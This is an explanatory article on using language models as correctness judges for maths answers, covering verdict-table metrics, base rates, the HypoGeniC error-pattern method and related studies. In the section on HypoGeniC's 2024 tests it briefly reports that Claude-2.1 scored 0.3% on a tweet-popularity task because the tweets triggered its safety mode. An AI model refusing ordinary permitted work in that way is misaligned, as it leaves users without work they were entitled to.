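# Using a Language Model to Judge Whether Another Model's Maths Answer Is Correct, Guided by Learned Error Patterns

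## What a correctness judge does and how its verdicts are scored

A correctness judge is a language model that reads a maths problem and another model's answer to it, then labels the answer "correct" or "wrong". The model that wrote the answer is the answering model, which many papers call the generator. Researchers use judges to mark benchmark runs, pick out good attempts from a batch and supply rewards when they train models. Some judges are given the right answer and some are not. A recent variant instead gives the judge a hint, which is a sentence about where the answering model tends to go wrong, learned from that model's past failures. Fu, Heddaya and Tan (2026), in *Automatically Generating Hard Math Problems from Hypothesis-Driven Error Analysis*, obtained such sentences from HypoGeniC, a tool in which a language model proposes hypotheses from labelled examples and then scores them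 against the labels. Each sentence is an error pattern, or a "hypothesis" in HypoGeniC's terminology. Fu and colleagues wanted to use the patterns to guide the writing of harder problems. But every pattern's score depends on a judge's verdicts, so it matters what can be inferred from them.

One problem from the pipeline is to find the remainder when 7¹⁰⁰ is divided by 25. Since 7² is 49, one less than 50, it leaves a remainder of −1, or equivalently 24. Squaring again shows that 7⁴ leaves a remainder of 1, and 7¹⁰⁰ is the 25th power of 7⁴, so the right answer is 1. Suppose the answering model finds the remainder for 7², mistakenly carries it through to the end, and replies 24. The judge has to give a one-word verdict on this reply, which should be "wrong" rather than "correct".

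### Four ways to check an answer

The simplest checker is a rule-based program with no language model. It extracts the final answer from the response, puts it into a standard form and compares it with the reference answer, which comes from an answer key or an expert. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, lists string rules, numerical tolerances and symbolic comparison as the usual methods. These programs easily distinguish 24 from 1, but they can wrongly reject a correct answer in an unexpected format. *TinyV* (2025) gives examples such as a response with f(x)=2x where the key has a space between the 2 and the x, or ∞ where the key has +∞. How often this happens varies considerably with the program and its settings.

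A language model can make the same comparison less literally. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) scored models on 339 problems from the Korean college entrance exam. They gave GPT-5 the response and the reference answer and asked only whether the two final answers had the same value, as ½ and 0.5 do. GPT-5 could see the working but did not assess its logic. It did not know which model had written the response, and it did not need to be able to solve the problem. However, a less literal judge can also accept wrong answers. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) compares several rule-based programs with OpenAI's o3 on the same answers. One program rejected a correct function because it was inside a LaTeX box, while o3 gave credit to a solution set that was only partly right.

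*Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) studied judges that receive only the problem and the response, without the reference answer, then write out some reasoning and end with a verdict. Such a judge has to work out for itself what remainder 7¹⁰⁰ leaves, or else find the mistake in the working. Finding a number is usually much harder than comparing two. *VerifyBench* (Yan, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) writes the task as R(q, r) without the reference answer and R(q, gt, r) with it, where q is the problem, r the response and gt the reference answer.

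The judge in Fu and colleagues' pipeline also works without a reference answer, but its prompt includes an error pattern. For the problem above, the pattern is that the model is likely to fail on modular arithmetic (arithmetic with remainders), divisibility and properties of integers. The judge has to decide whether the pattern applies and then, in light of it, whether the answer is correct or wrong. The pattern does apply here, which gives the judge some reason to distrust the answer 24, but it would have the same reason to distrust an answer of 1. Because this kind of pattern describes problems, the judge has to rely on its own mathematics to tell a right answer from a wrong one to the same problem.

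People also combine symbolic matchers with model judges. The training set-up in *Self-Retrospection Distillation* (2026) matches maths answers symbolically first, and uses a model only when the reference answer is a free-form description that no matcher can verify.

### Why use a model as judge

One reason to use a language model as a judge is that a right answer can be written in many equivalent forms. Another is that it costs less than human marking. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJury*, collected 64,824 verdicts for each judge setting they compared, far more than a team of human markers would be willing to produce. Model judges still cost money, and the cost grows with the number of answers and the length of what the judge reads and writes, which is why Laddha and colleagues studied judges of 14 billion parameters or fewer.

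Park and colleagues used a judge to score a benchmark, but a judge can also choose among sampled answers. Zhou and colleagues drew 64 responses per problem from each answering model and kept those that the judge accepted. On 181 fairly easy problems, with GPT-4o as judge, this cut the gap between a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model and the 27-billion-parameter version from 10.3 points to 2.5. In reinforcement learning, the judge gives each response a reward of 1 or 0, and training makes the rewarded kind more likely. Gupta and Joshi point out that training then amplifies whatever the judge accepts, including wrong answers.

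Language models have been used as judges for only a few years. In *Judging the Judges*, Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024) still described human evaluation as the gold standard, though expensive and slow, and exact text matching as a cheap substitute that rejects valid answers. By then it was already common to ask a second model instead. In the same year, *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* (2024) tested judges as error detectors and found that strong models of the day, including GPT-4 and Claude 3, caught only a small share of the errors. Developers then began using checkers in training. According to Yan and colleagues, DeepSeek-R1 took its rewards from rules and Seed1.5-Thinking from a model. By late 2026, *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) described verification as the bottleneck, because models now produce papers much faster than people can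 referee them.

### The verdict table

Scoring a judge requires a set of answers already marked "correct" or "wrong". The mark treated as true for a given answer is called its reference label. This is different from the reference answer. For the problem above, the reference answer is 1, and the reference label on the reply 24 is "wrong". A judge that never sees a reference answer can therefore still be scored against reference labels. These labels often come from a rule-based program, as they did for Laddha and colleagues, and can contain errors.

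Each verdict then falls into one of four cells.

| | Reference label "wrong" | Reference label "correct" |
|---|---|---|
| Judge says "wrong" | detected error | false alarm |
| Judge says "correct" | miss | accepted correct answer |

Two rates describe the judge, one for each column. The detection rate is the share of wrong answers that the judge labels wrong; the rest of that column are misses. The acceptance rate is the share of correct answers that it labels correct, and what remains there are false alarms. The base rate, the share of all answers in the set that are wrong, belongs to the answering model and the problems and has nothing to do with the judge. Accuracy, the share of verdicts that match the reference labels, mixes all three:

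accuracy = base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × acceptance rate

Balanced accuracy leaves the base rate out and averages the two columns:

balanced accuracy = (detection rate + acceptance rate) ÷ 2

Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, recommend using balanced accuracy to choose between judges. The Youden index, which is the detection rate plus the acceptance rate minus one, ranks judges in the same order.

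Sometimes an output fits none of the four cells because the judge reaches its output limit before giving a verdict, or ends with something that a script can't parse. Zhou and colleagues count such an output as half "correct" and half "wrong". Laddha and colleagues record it as "undefined", which matches neither label and so lowers accuracy. The choice can matter for a judge that often fails to finish.

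Whether misses or false alarms do more harm depends on how the verdicts are used. When many agents build on each other's lemmas, accepting one false lemma can invalidate every result that relies on it, while wrongly rejecting a lemma only means another attempt. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* therefore aims to make its checker's detection rate as high as possible while keeping the share of valid solutions it rejects under a small limit. Someone who wants a fair benchmark score has less reason to prioritise avoiding either error, since misses raise the score and false alarms lower it.

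### One hundred answers, 23 of them wrong

Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, the answering model in Fu and colleagues' experiments, solves 77% of MATH, a standard benchmark of competition problems. Take 100 answers at that rate, 23 of them wrong, and two judges. One prints "correct" whatever it reads. The other detects 68% of the wrong answers and accepts 90% of the correct ones. The 68% is a measured figure, which Zhou and colleagues report for Qwen2.5-72B judging maths answers by Llama-3.1-8B without a reference. The 90% is a round number for the sake of the example. Rounded to whole answers, the results are these:

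| | Always "correct" | Detects 68%, accepts 90% |
|---|---|---|
| Detected errors | 0 | 16 |
| Misses | 23 | 7 |
| Accepted correct answers | 77 | 69 |
| False alarms | 0 | 8 |
| Accuracy | 77% | 85% |
| Balanced accuracy | 50% | 79% |

A judge that finds two thirds of the errors scores eight points higher on accuracy than one that does not read the answers, and 29 points higher on balanced accuracy. Even the better judge needs to be used with some caution, since 8 of its 24 "wrong" verdicts are false alarms.

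Some real judges behave much like the constant judge. When Qwen2.5-72B judged maths answers by Qwen3-32B, a stronger model than Llama-3.1-8B, it detected only 17% of the errors. Zhou and colleagues also found that acceptance rates approach 100% as the answering model gets stronger. On the 100 answers above, a judge that detected 17% of the errors and accepted every correct answer would be 81% accurate, four points more than the constant judge.

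Accuracy can also rise while detection falls. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to judge two models' answers to the 2025 AIME, an American competition for strong school students. GPT-4o's accuracy was 59.2% on the weaker model's answers and 73.0% on the stronger model's. But its detection rate dropped from 58.3% to 34.4%, while its acceptance rate rose from 60.8% to 85.1%, and balanced accuracy stayed just under 60% both times. These figures imply that roughly two thirds of the weaker model's answers were wrong, compared with only about a quarter of the stronger model's. GPT-4o was no better at telling correct answers from wrong ones, but its accuracy rose because it accepted answers more readily from a set in which more were correct.

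A judge beats the constant judge on accuracy only when the errors it detects outnumber its false alarms. For the judge in the table, that requires an error base rate above about 13%, and the best models now have far lower error rates on many exams. In Park and colleagues' results, Gemini 3 Pro at its high reasoning setting scored 99.4%, or two wrong answers in 339. On that set, the constant judge would also score 99.4%, while the judge with the 68% detection rate would score about 90%, raising about 34 false alarms to find one or two errors. An accuracy figure is therefore very hard to interpret without its base rate, and this applies to pattern accuracy, the plain accuracy figure that HypoGeniC attaches to each error pattern.

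### Which class is "positive"

Most papers describe these rates in terms from medical testing, but they differ on what counts as a positive result. Zhou and colleagues and Gupta and Joshi treat "correct" as the positive class. The detection rate is then the true negative rate, the acceptance rate is the true positive rate, or recall, and a miss is a false positive. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* (2026) does the reverse when scoring whole proofs, counting a proof as positive if it has at least one incorrect step. *Evaluating LLMs at Detecting Errors in LLM Responses* likewise uses "recall" for the share of errors found. A judge with "high recall" may therefore catch nearly every mistake or accept nearly every correct answer, depending on the paper's definitions.

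Swapping the positive class only changes which name goes with which rate for detection and acceptance. As Collot and colleagues explain, the two rates trade places and balanced accuracy does not change. Precision is the share of "positive" verdicts that are right, so the swap changes what it measures. For the better judge in the table, precision is 90% with "correct" as positive and 67% with "wrong" as positive. Precision also depends on the base rate, as the formula in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (2025) shows by including the answering model's own accuracy.

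The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, has both problems, and many papers report it as their main score. The better judge has an F1 of 0.90 under one convention and 0.68 under the other. The judge that always prints "correct" gets 0.87 if "correct" is the positive class and zero if "wrong" is.

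## How error patterns are learned from labelled answers

Fu and colleagues obtained their error patterns using HypoGeniC. Zhou, Liu and colleagues built this algorithm to find explanations in social science data, such as what distinguishes a fake hotel review from a genuine one (*Hypothesis Generation with Large Language Models*, 2024). It works the same way whatever the labels mean, so this section uses maths answers as its example.

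### From ten examples to a bank of patterns

HypoGeniC starts with ten labelled examples. For maths errors, each example is a problem, a reply and the label "correct" or "wrong". A language model reads all ten and proposes one-sentence patterns that might explain the labels, such as that the answering model tends to fail on modular arithmetic. These patterns go into a bank. Zhou, Liu and colleagues tried two bank sizes, 3 patterns and 20.

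The program then goes through the training examples one at a time. For each example, it takes the k patterns with the highest reward, a score explained below. It asks the model to predict the label once per pattern, with only that pattern in the prompt. It then compares the predictions with the true label and updates the record of every pattern it used. The value of k is 2 for the small bank and 10 for the large one.

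If enough of these predictions are wrong, the example goes into a separate store called the wrong-example bank, which collects examples that the current patterns fail to explain. Once the store holds ten examples, the model reads them and writes new patterns, one for the small bank or five for the large one. The program then empties the store and keeps the patterns with the highest rewards, whether old or new. The number of wrong predictions needed to put an example in the store rises steadily during training, so the patterns change less often as training goes on.

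A new pattern needs an accuracy score before it can be compared with the old ones. The program computes this score from the wrong examples in the store and the ten examples it started with. Zhou, Liu and colleagues included the starting examples because patterns written near the end of training have few chances to be tested, and their accuracies would otherwise probably be biased. Some bias seems likely to remain, because the model wrote the new pattern to fit the stored examples, on which the old patterns had failed. Two patterns in the same bank can therefore have accuracies based on different examples, some of which the model had already seen when it wrote one of the patterns.

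### The reward formula

The reward has two terms:

reward = (correct predictions ÷ examples tried) + α × √(log t ÷ examples tried)

The first term is the pattern's accuracy so far. The second is a bonus for patterns the program has tried only a few times. Here t is the number of training examples the program has gone through, and α sets the size of the bonus; Zhou, Liu and colleagues used 0.5. The bonus shrinks each time the program tries the pattern. It grows slowly while the pattern goes unused, because t keeps rising and the pattern's own count does not. A pattern that did badly by chance on its first few examples can therefore be tried again, provided that it stays in the bank.

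The formula comes from the upper confidence bound algorithm for "multi-armed bandit" problems, in which a gambler chooses between slot machines while still learning how well each one pays. Each pattern corresponds to a machine and each training example to a pull. The analogy is loose because HypoGeniC tests several patterns on each example and adds new patterns during training.

Suppose that k is 2 and the bank holds three patterns, one each for the answering model's failures on modular arithmetic, geometry and counting problems. After 40 examples, the modular arithmetic pattern has 24 correct predictions out of 30. Its accuracy is 0.800 and its bonus, using natural logarithms, is 0.175, so its reward is 0.975. The table shows each pattern's correct predictions, examples tried and reward over the next two updates.

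| | Modular arithmetic | Geometry | Counting |
|---|---|---|---|
| After 40 examples | 24 of 30; 0.975 | 20 of 30; 0.842 | 13 of 20; 0.865 |
| After 41 examples | 25 of 31; 0.980 | 20 of 30; 0.843 | 13 of 21; 0.829 |
| After 42 examples | 25 of 32; 0.952 | 20 of 31; 0.819 | 13 of 21; 0.830 |

On example 41, the program picks the modular arithmetic and counting patterns. Counting is slightly less accurate than geometry, at 65% against 67%, but it has a shorter record and so gets a larger bonus. Suppose modular arithmetic leads to a correct prediction and counting to a wrong one. Counting then ranks just below geometry, so the program picks modular arithmetic and geometry for example 42. This time both predictions are wrong. If the threshold at this point is two wrong predictions, example 42 goes into the wrong-example bank, whereas example 41 did not. Counting now ranks above geometry again,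 so the program will pick it next. A single prediction swapped the two patterns each time, so small differences in reward mean very little.

### The 2024 tests

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tested HypoGeniC on four tasks with Claude-2.1, Mixtral and GPT-3.5-turbo, using 200 training and 300 test examples for each task. One task was synthetic. The models had to predict the colour of the shoes a customer would buy, and the hidden rule was that the shoes match the shirt. All three models found the rule, but Mixtral scored only 98% because it sometimes ignored the rule and picked another colour for the sake of "variety".

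The other three tasks used real data. In the first, the model had to tell genuine reviews of Chicago hotels from fictitious ones, which people do at about chance level. In the other two, it had to pick which of two headlines for the same article drew more clicks, and which of two tweets by the same author on the same topic drew more retweets. The main comparison was with few-shot prompting, where the model sees three labelled examples and no pattern. The table gives test accuracy in per cent.

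| Task and model | Few-shot | HypoGeniC, best configuration | HypoGeniC, single best pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, Claude-2.1 | 51.0 | 75.3 | 67.3 |
| Reviews, Mixtral | 56.3 | 68.0 | 61.3 |
| Reviews, GPT-3.5-turbo | 55.0 | 60.7 | 57.3 |
| Headlines, Claude-2.1 | 60.0 | 61.3 | 57.7 |
| Headlines, Mixtral | 55.3 | 60.3 | 57.7 |
| Headlines, GPT-3.5-turbo | 60.0 | 63.7 | 58.7 |
| Tweets, Claude-2.1 | 0.3 | 62.0 | 62.0 |
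| Tweets, Mixtral | 48.7 | 62.7 | 59.3 |
| Tweets, GPT-3.5-turbo | 62.0 | 61.0 | 56.3 |

Averaged over the three models, the best configurations beat few-shot prompting by 13.9 points on reviews, 3.3 on headlines and 24.9 on tweets. Few-shot prompting did better only for GPT-3.5-turbo on tweets, scoring 62.0% against 61.0%. Most of the gain on tweets comes from Claude-2.1, whose few-shot score was 0.3% because the tweets triggered its safety mode. Without Claude-2.1, the average gain on tweets is 6.5 points.

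The "best configuration" column also favours HypoGeniC, because it reports the best test result over all settings, training set sizes and ways of combining the patterns, while the few-shot baseline had far fewer configurations. The last column comes from a narrower comparison that uses all 200 training examples and puts only the most accurate pattern in the prompt, although it still takes the better of the two bank sizes. This is closer to the method of Fu and colleagues, who score one pattern at a time. In this comparison, the average gain on reviews drops to about 8 points and the gain on headlines disappears. Even in the best configurations, none of the headline gains was statistically significant at the 95% level, because most of these figures have a margin of error of five or six points.

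Rewriting the patterns seems to help. It added 5.8 points on reviews, 8.1 on headlines and 7.0 on tweets compared with using the best of the initial patterns. Part of this gain comes from GPT-3.5-turbo, which did badly when the patterns weren't rewritten because it couldn't fit all the training examples into one prompt.

Accuracy also depended heavily on which model applied the patterns. When GPT-3.5-turbo wrote the patterns for the review task, accuracy was 57.3% if GPT-3.5-turbo also applied them and 75.3% if Claude-2.1 did. A pattern's high accuracy could therefore mean that the pattern is informative or just that the model applying it is good at the task.

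Zhou, Liu and colleagues left maths out because, they argued, hypotheses in maths and physics are hard to express in natural language and usually need symbolic parsers. Fu and colleagues, who include Chenhao Tan, one of HypoGeniC's original developers, avoid this difficulty by using hypotheses about a model's behaviour. A hypothesis like "the model fails on modular arithmetic" is as easy to put into words as a claim about hotel reviews.

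### How later tests rate the method

*HypoBench* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared six methods of generating hypotheses, using four language models and 194 datasets. Several members of the team had also worked on HypoGeniC. Methods that learn from data did better than prompting with a few examples or none, and methods that also draw on published literature did best.

Liu and colleagues' synthetic datasets show more clearly what these methods miss, because the true patterns are known. In the easiest versions, the best model found 93.8% of them. The researchers then made the task harder by flipping some labels, adding irrelevant features, making the outcome depend on combinations of features, or hiding the features in ordinary prose. As difficulty increased, the share found by the best combination of model and method fell to 38.8%. Maths errors probably resemble the harder datasets,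 because some reference labels are wrong and a problem often needs several skills at once, none of which are stated in its text.

Sengupta, S I and colleagues (2026), who were not part of the original group, reported weaker results for HypoGeniC in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*. They compared it with their own system, ExperiGen, in which one agent proposes hypotheses and another runs statistical tests on them. GPT-4o made the predictions on ten tasks. On the main test sets, HypoGeniC did better than few-shot prompting on four tasks, worse on five and the same on one. It scored 12 points higher than few-shot prompting at predicting which of two arguments is more persuasive, and about 9 points lower at detecting signs of stress in Reddit posts. ExperiGen beat HypoGeniC on all ten tasks, though developers probably tune their own system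 more carefully than a baseline.

*HypoForge* (2026) introduces another alternative to HypoGeniC and measures how many reference hypotheses each method recovers. HypoGeniC's hit rate was 0.472, compared with 0.516 for asking a model with no examples and 0.522 for few-shot prompting. These gaps are about the size of the reported uncertainty (±0.050 for HypoGeniC), so they are only weak evidence that HypoGeniC is worse than plain prompting, but the result is still disappointing because HypoGeniC takes many more steps.

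Sengupta and colleagues also object to scoring patterns by predictive accuracy alone. In their example from US Congress speeches, HypotheSAEs, another pattern-finding method, picked out the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" as a sign of a Republican speaker. The phrase is used mainly by the majority party, and 95% of the speeches came from sessions with a Republican majority. In sessions with a Democratic majority, the relationship reverses. When data scientists reviewed the hypotheses by hand, they rejected 20–25% of those from earlier methods and under 5% of ExperiGen's. A pattern in maths errors could easily depend on the dataset too. If a benchmark's geometry problems happen to be longer than the rest, and the answering model has trouble with long problems, then "fails on geometry" will predict its errors well on that benchmark and badly on a set of short geometry problems.

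### Adapting the method to maths errors

Fu and colleagues had their answering model, Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, attempt each MATH problem five times, and kept only the problems it got wrong every time. They reasoned that five failures in a row are more likely to reflect a systematic weakness than bad luck. The arithmetic supports this, since a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem fails all five attempts only about 3% of the time, while a model with a 20% chance does so about 33% of the time. However, the filter doesn't remove problems whose reference answers are wrong. A model that solves such a problem correctly every time is marked wrong every time, so these problems are probably more common after filtering.

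It is unclear how many correct answers HypoGeniC received. Fu and colleagues describe its input as the set of consistently failed problems, so every label should be "wrong". Yet in their prompt they include a slot for a "correct" or "wrong" label on each answer, and ask what kinds of problem go with each label. A model given only failures can learn what the failed problems have in common, but not what separates them from the solved ones. If a third of the benchmark is algebra, roughly a third of the failures will be algebra too, even when the answering model is no worse at algebra than at anything else.

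The prompt also gives the pattern-writing model a fixed list of mathematical concepts and tells it to use nothing else. Fu and colleagues tried five lists to see how specific the concepts should be. They made four of them by having a language model extract concepts from MATH at increasing levels of detail:

- The coarsest has seven broad subjects, such as algebra, geometry and number theory.
- The next, which they call "low granularity", has seven groups of skills, such as "Modular arithmetic, divisibility, integer properties".
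- The middle list has eight longer groups, which mention topics like the Chinese remainder theorem and inclusion–exclusion.
- The finest breaks these down into individual techniques, such as divisibility tests for the numbers from 2 to 11.

The fifth list, used as a baseline, comes from earlier work on generating difficult maths questions. It has more than a hundred heavily overlapping skill labels, including five for complex numbers. The low-granularity list gave the most accurate patterns overall. Fu and colleagues attribute the baseline list's poor results in generating hard problems to its redundancy.

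Under the prompt's rules, a pattern cannot include reasons ("because of…"), particular solution steps, or conditions such as "especially when the problem is…". It also cannot use the word "complex", because it is too vague. Half of the patterns should name a single concept and half should combine two or more. The model is also instructed to check the solving steps carefully and work out where the mistake happened, even though it cannot include this information in the pattern.

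These restrictions make sense if the aim is to write harder problems, since a list of topics is easy to turn into new questions, but they are less helpful to a judge. A pattern such as "often reports the remainder from an intermediate step as the final answer" would give the judge a specific error to check for in the reply of 24 to the 7¹⁰⁰ problem, but it is excluded because it mentions a step. Fu and colleagues also acknowledge that a topic may not be the real cause of a failure. The cause may instead be the problem's wording, the length of the calculation, or an auxiliary skill, as when a geometry problem requires solving a system of equations. They suggest that a different prompt could target patterns in wording or solution length.

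They ran HypoGeniC with three pattern-writing models: GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-14B with thinking mode off. GPT-4.1-mini's patterns had the highest accuracies. But as the 2024 review results showed, this kind of comparison cannot separate the quality of the patterns from the model's skill at applying them if the same model does both the writing and the applying.

Fu and colleagues kept the top fifteen patterns for each configuration, many of which are near-duplicates. With the coarsest list, three of the fifteen are rewordings of the same claim, that the model fails on problems combining prealgebra and algebra, yet their scores differ considerably. HypoGeniC's training loop ranks patterns by reward and has no step that merges paraphrases. Zhou, Liu and colleagues wrote a procedure for pruning overlapping patterns, but they use it in some of their methods for combining patterns at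 test time, not during training.

### Other ways to mine failures

ErrorMap starts from the mistakes in the answers instead of the topics of the problems. In *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas*, Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues (2026) use a language model to analyse each wrong answer alongside the question, the reference answer where there is one, and correct answers from other models. The model lists the steps or facts that the solution requires, checks the wrong answer against each one, and gives a short label to the first major error, because later errors often follow from it. A language model then groups the labels into categories and refines them over several rounds.

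Ashury-Tahan and colleagues applied this to about 7,000 failures by 83 models on 35 datasets and arrived at 17 error categories, including logical reasoning errors, computation errors, counting errors and missing required elements. On three benchmarks known for demanding reasoning, including the olympiad-level maths set Omni-MATH, about 44% of the errors looked more technical than logical. This is a good reason to be cautious about patterns based on topic. If the answering model fails on number theory problems because it makes multiplication errors, a pattern about number theory will miss the same errors in other topics.

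ErrorMap's validation results are encouraging, but the tests were not very demanding. The categories covered 95.2% of the errors. When a second language model chose between the category assigned to an error and a random alternative, it picked the assigned one 92% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. ErrorMap also looks only at wrong answers, so it can show how many of them have a missing element but not how many correct answers have the same flaw. Judging an answer would require both figures.

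*Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues, 2025) defines two measures for this comparison. A pattern's coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall under it. Its error ratio is the number of wrong answers under the pattern divided by the number of correct ones.

In the earlier example, 23 of the 100 answers are wrong. If 12 of the 100 are answers to modular arithmetic problems and six of those 12 are wrong, the pattern "fails on modular arithmetic" has a coverage of 6/23, or 26%, and an error ratio of 1. A judge that used only this pattern would label these 12 answers wrong and all others correct, so it would detect six errors and raise six false alarms. Its accuracy would be 77%, the same as that of a judge that labels every answer "correct". A topic pattern can therefore improve on that accuracy by itself only if its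 error ratio is above 1, meaning that the model gets more answers on the topic wrong than right.

Topics like that may be rare for good models. Stringham and colleagues looked for them in MathCAMPS, a set of 4,900 school maths problems sorted into 49 curriculum standards, using an error ratio of 0.5 as the cutoff. They excluded one standard with 0% accuracy as an outlier. Five standards reached the cutoff for GPT-3.5-turbo and together covered 37.6% of its errors. Only one reached it for GPT-4o, covering 11.2% of its errors. The cutoff is reasonable for their purpose of warning people when not to trust a model, but a judge relying on the topic alone would need twice that ratio to break even.

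They then tested whether four automatic methods could rediscover these known weaknesses. The simplest, Direct, gives GPT-4o all the wrong answers at once and asks what they have in common. This resembles HypoGeniC's first step without the updates. D5 contrasts wrong answers with correct ones. IntegrAI and Mapper Graphs first cluster the problems by their embeddings (numerical representations of the text), and a language model then describes each cluster. Another model, o3-mini, rated how well the descriptions matched the known patterns on a scale from 1 to 5, and its ratings agreed closely with a human's.

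Direct did best overall. On a scale where 4 means a strong match, its average ratings on MathCAMPS ranged from 2.86 to 3.92, depending on the answering model, when it saw no chains of thought. D5 ranged from 2.40 to 3.43, so showing the method correct answers for contrast did not help here. IntegrAI did not exceed 3.25 in any test. Stringham and colleagues checked some of the descriptions by hand and found that those rated 3 often left out key aspects of the weakness. HypoGeniC was not among the four methods, so whether its updates would improve on Direct for maths errors is unknown.

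Giving the methods the answering model's chain of thought had mixed effects. Where it made results worse, the descriptions tended to become general remarks about complexity or the number of steps. Fu and colleagues' ban on conditions and on the word "complex" seems more sensible given this result, because it targets the same kind of vagueness.

Even an accurate pattern is useful only if the person or judge model using it can tell when it applies. Stringham and colleagues taught 20 people descriptions of a model's strengths and weaknesses, and tested before and after whether they could predict its failures on multiple-choice questions. Eighteen improved. Their accuracy rose from 60% to 92% on elementary mathematics, but fell from 50% to 8% on machine learning questions, apparently because people applied descriptions that did not clearly fit.

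## How the judge turns a pattern into a verdict

Fu and colleagues give their judge the same prompt for all five concept lists, with only the pattern, the problem and the answer changing.

### The judging prompt

The judge is prompted to act as a professional maths teacher who has to decide whether an answer is correct. The teacher has supposedly learned "from past experience" that language models are more likely to fail on certain concepts. The pattern, the problem and the answer follow, in that order. The judge then has to think step by step about whether the pattern applies, decide "based on the pattern" whether the answer is correct or wrong, and end with a one-word label.

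Neither step requires the judge to solve the problem or go through the working. The judge gets no reference answer and no figures on how often the answering model fails overall, how often it fails on modular arithmetic, or how accurate the pattern was on earlier examples. A real teacher with this experience would have some idea whether "likely to fail" meant one answer in ten or one in two.

The wording closely follows the prompt that Zhou, Liu and colleagues wrote for detecting fake hotel reviews, but the two tasks differ in three important ways. First, a review pattern describes the text being judged, such as whether it mentions a wedding or another special occasion, whereas a topic pattern describes only the problem. Second, Zhou, Liu and colleagues asked for patterns in pairs, one about truthful reviews and one about deceptive ones, although many of the results covered only one side.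 Fu and colleagues' patterns all indicate a wrong answer, so the judge gets no guidance when a pattern doesn't apply. Third, a maths judge can work out the answer, whereas a review judge has only clues of this kind, because nobody can tell from a review alone whether its author stayed at the hotel.

### Choosing and combining patterns

Fu and colleagues also wrote a version of the prompt for several patterns at once, in which the judge first considers which ones apply, but they report results only for single patterns. The longer version could easily make a judge too ready to mark answers wrong, because a judge shown all fifteen top patterns from the low-granularity list could find one that applies to almost any problem. Those patterns mention all seven of the list's skill groups, and two are about "multi-step reasoning, deduction, diagram use", which describes most competition problems.

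HypoGeniC has four more careful ways to use a bank of patterns:

- **Best accuracy.** The judge sees only the pattern with the highest training accuracy.
- **Filter and weighted vote.** A model decides which of the top patterns are relevant to the case and makes one prediction with each. Each prediction counts in proportion to its pattern's training accuracy, and the label with the larger total wins.
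- **Single-step adaptive.** The prompt lists several patterns, each with five training examples that it got right. The model picks the pattern whose examples most resemble the new case and applies it, all in one reply.
- **Two-step adaptive.** The model picks a pattern in the same way, then makes its prediction in a second prompt that contains only that pattern.

In a weighted vote, several weak patterns can outweigh a strong one. Suppose a pattern with 80% accuracy points to "correct", while two others, with accuracies of 65% and 60%, point to "wrong". The totals are 0.80 and 1.25, so the answer counts as wrong. Zhou, Liu and colleagues think something like this happened to Claude-2.1 in the shoe-colour task, where it probably treated inaccurate patterns as relevant and they outweighed the right one. Topic patterns have another problem. The filter keeps only those that apply, and each is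 a reason to say "wrong", so the vote will be unanimous unless the judge also does some maths of its own.

Before either adaptive method runs, a program removes overlapping patterns. It records which training examples each pattern got right, measures how similar these records are for each pair of patterns, and keeps the set with the highest total accuracy in which no two patterns are too similar. It uses cosine similarity, which here is the number of examples both patterns got right divided by the geometric mean of their individual totals. For the larger bank, the limit is 0.7, which can rule out keeping two accurate patterns together even if their topics are very different. If two patterns are tested on the same examples and each gets 80% right, they must both be right on at least 60% of them, so their similarity is at least 0.75. HypoGeniC tests patterns on partly different examples, so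 the measured similarity can be lower, but it then depends partly on which examples each pattern was tested on.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues tried all four methods on the original hotel reviews and on a second set from other cities and websites. The table gives accuracy in per cent, averaged over their three models.

| Method | Original reviews | New reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 62.0 | 65.7 |
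| Filter and weighted vote | 61.8 | 63.8 |
| Single-step adaptive | 62.9 | 58.2 |
| Two-step adaptive | 61.2 | 64.8 |

On the original reviews, the methods performed too similarly to rank. On the new ones, single-step adaptive did worst with all three models. Zhou, Liu and colleagues attribute this to the training examples in its prompt, which seem to influence the prediction even though the model should use only the pattern it chose. The two-step method avoids this problem by leaving the examples out of the final prompt. A maths judge that sees worked examples from one benchmark could have the same problem when judging answers from another.

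They also calculated how accurate the model would be if it always chose the best pattern for each case in hindsight. The result was 88.6% on reviews, 84.1% on headlines and 88% on tweets, which they take as a sign that the patterns are good. This is weak evidence, because three independent coin tosses would include the right answer to a two-way question at least once 87.5% of the time.

### What the judge can learn from a pattern

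Bayes' rule separates what the judge knows before reading an answer from what it finds out by reading it. The chance that an answer is wrong, given the verdict "wrong", is

(base rate × detection rate) ÷ (base rate × detection rate + (1 − base rate) × false alarm rate)

where the false alarm rate is one minus the acceptance rate. The calculation is easier in odds. The odds that an answer is wrong, before any verdict, are the base rate divided by one minus the base rate. A "wrong" verdict multiplies these odds by the detection rate divided by the false alarm rate.

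The judge from the earlier example detects 68% of wrong answers and raises false alarms on 10% of correct ones, so its "wrong" verdict multiplies the odds that an answer is wrong by 6.8. The table compares two base rates of wrong answers. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct gets 23% of MATH problems wrong, and it got 55% wrong on 20 new problems that Fu and colleagues generated from the modular arithmetic pattern.

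| | Base rate 23% | Base rate 55% |
|---|---|---|
| Odds of an error before the verdict | 0.30 | 1.22 |
| Odds after the verdict "wrong" | 2.03 | 8.31 |
| Chance of an error after "wrong" | 67% | 89% |
| Chance of an error after "correct" | 10% | 30% |

A "wrong" verdict is much more reliable in the second column, although the judge is no better at maths there. The 55% is rough because 20 problems give a margin of error of about 22 points either way. The calculation also assumes the judge does equally well on both sets, but topics that are hard for the answering model may be hard for the judge too. If the judge's detection rate fell to 40% and its false alarm rate rose to 20%, a "wrong" verdict at the higher base rate would be correct only 71% of the time.

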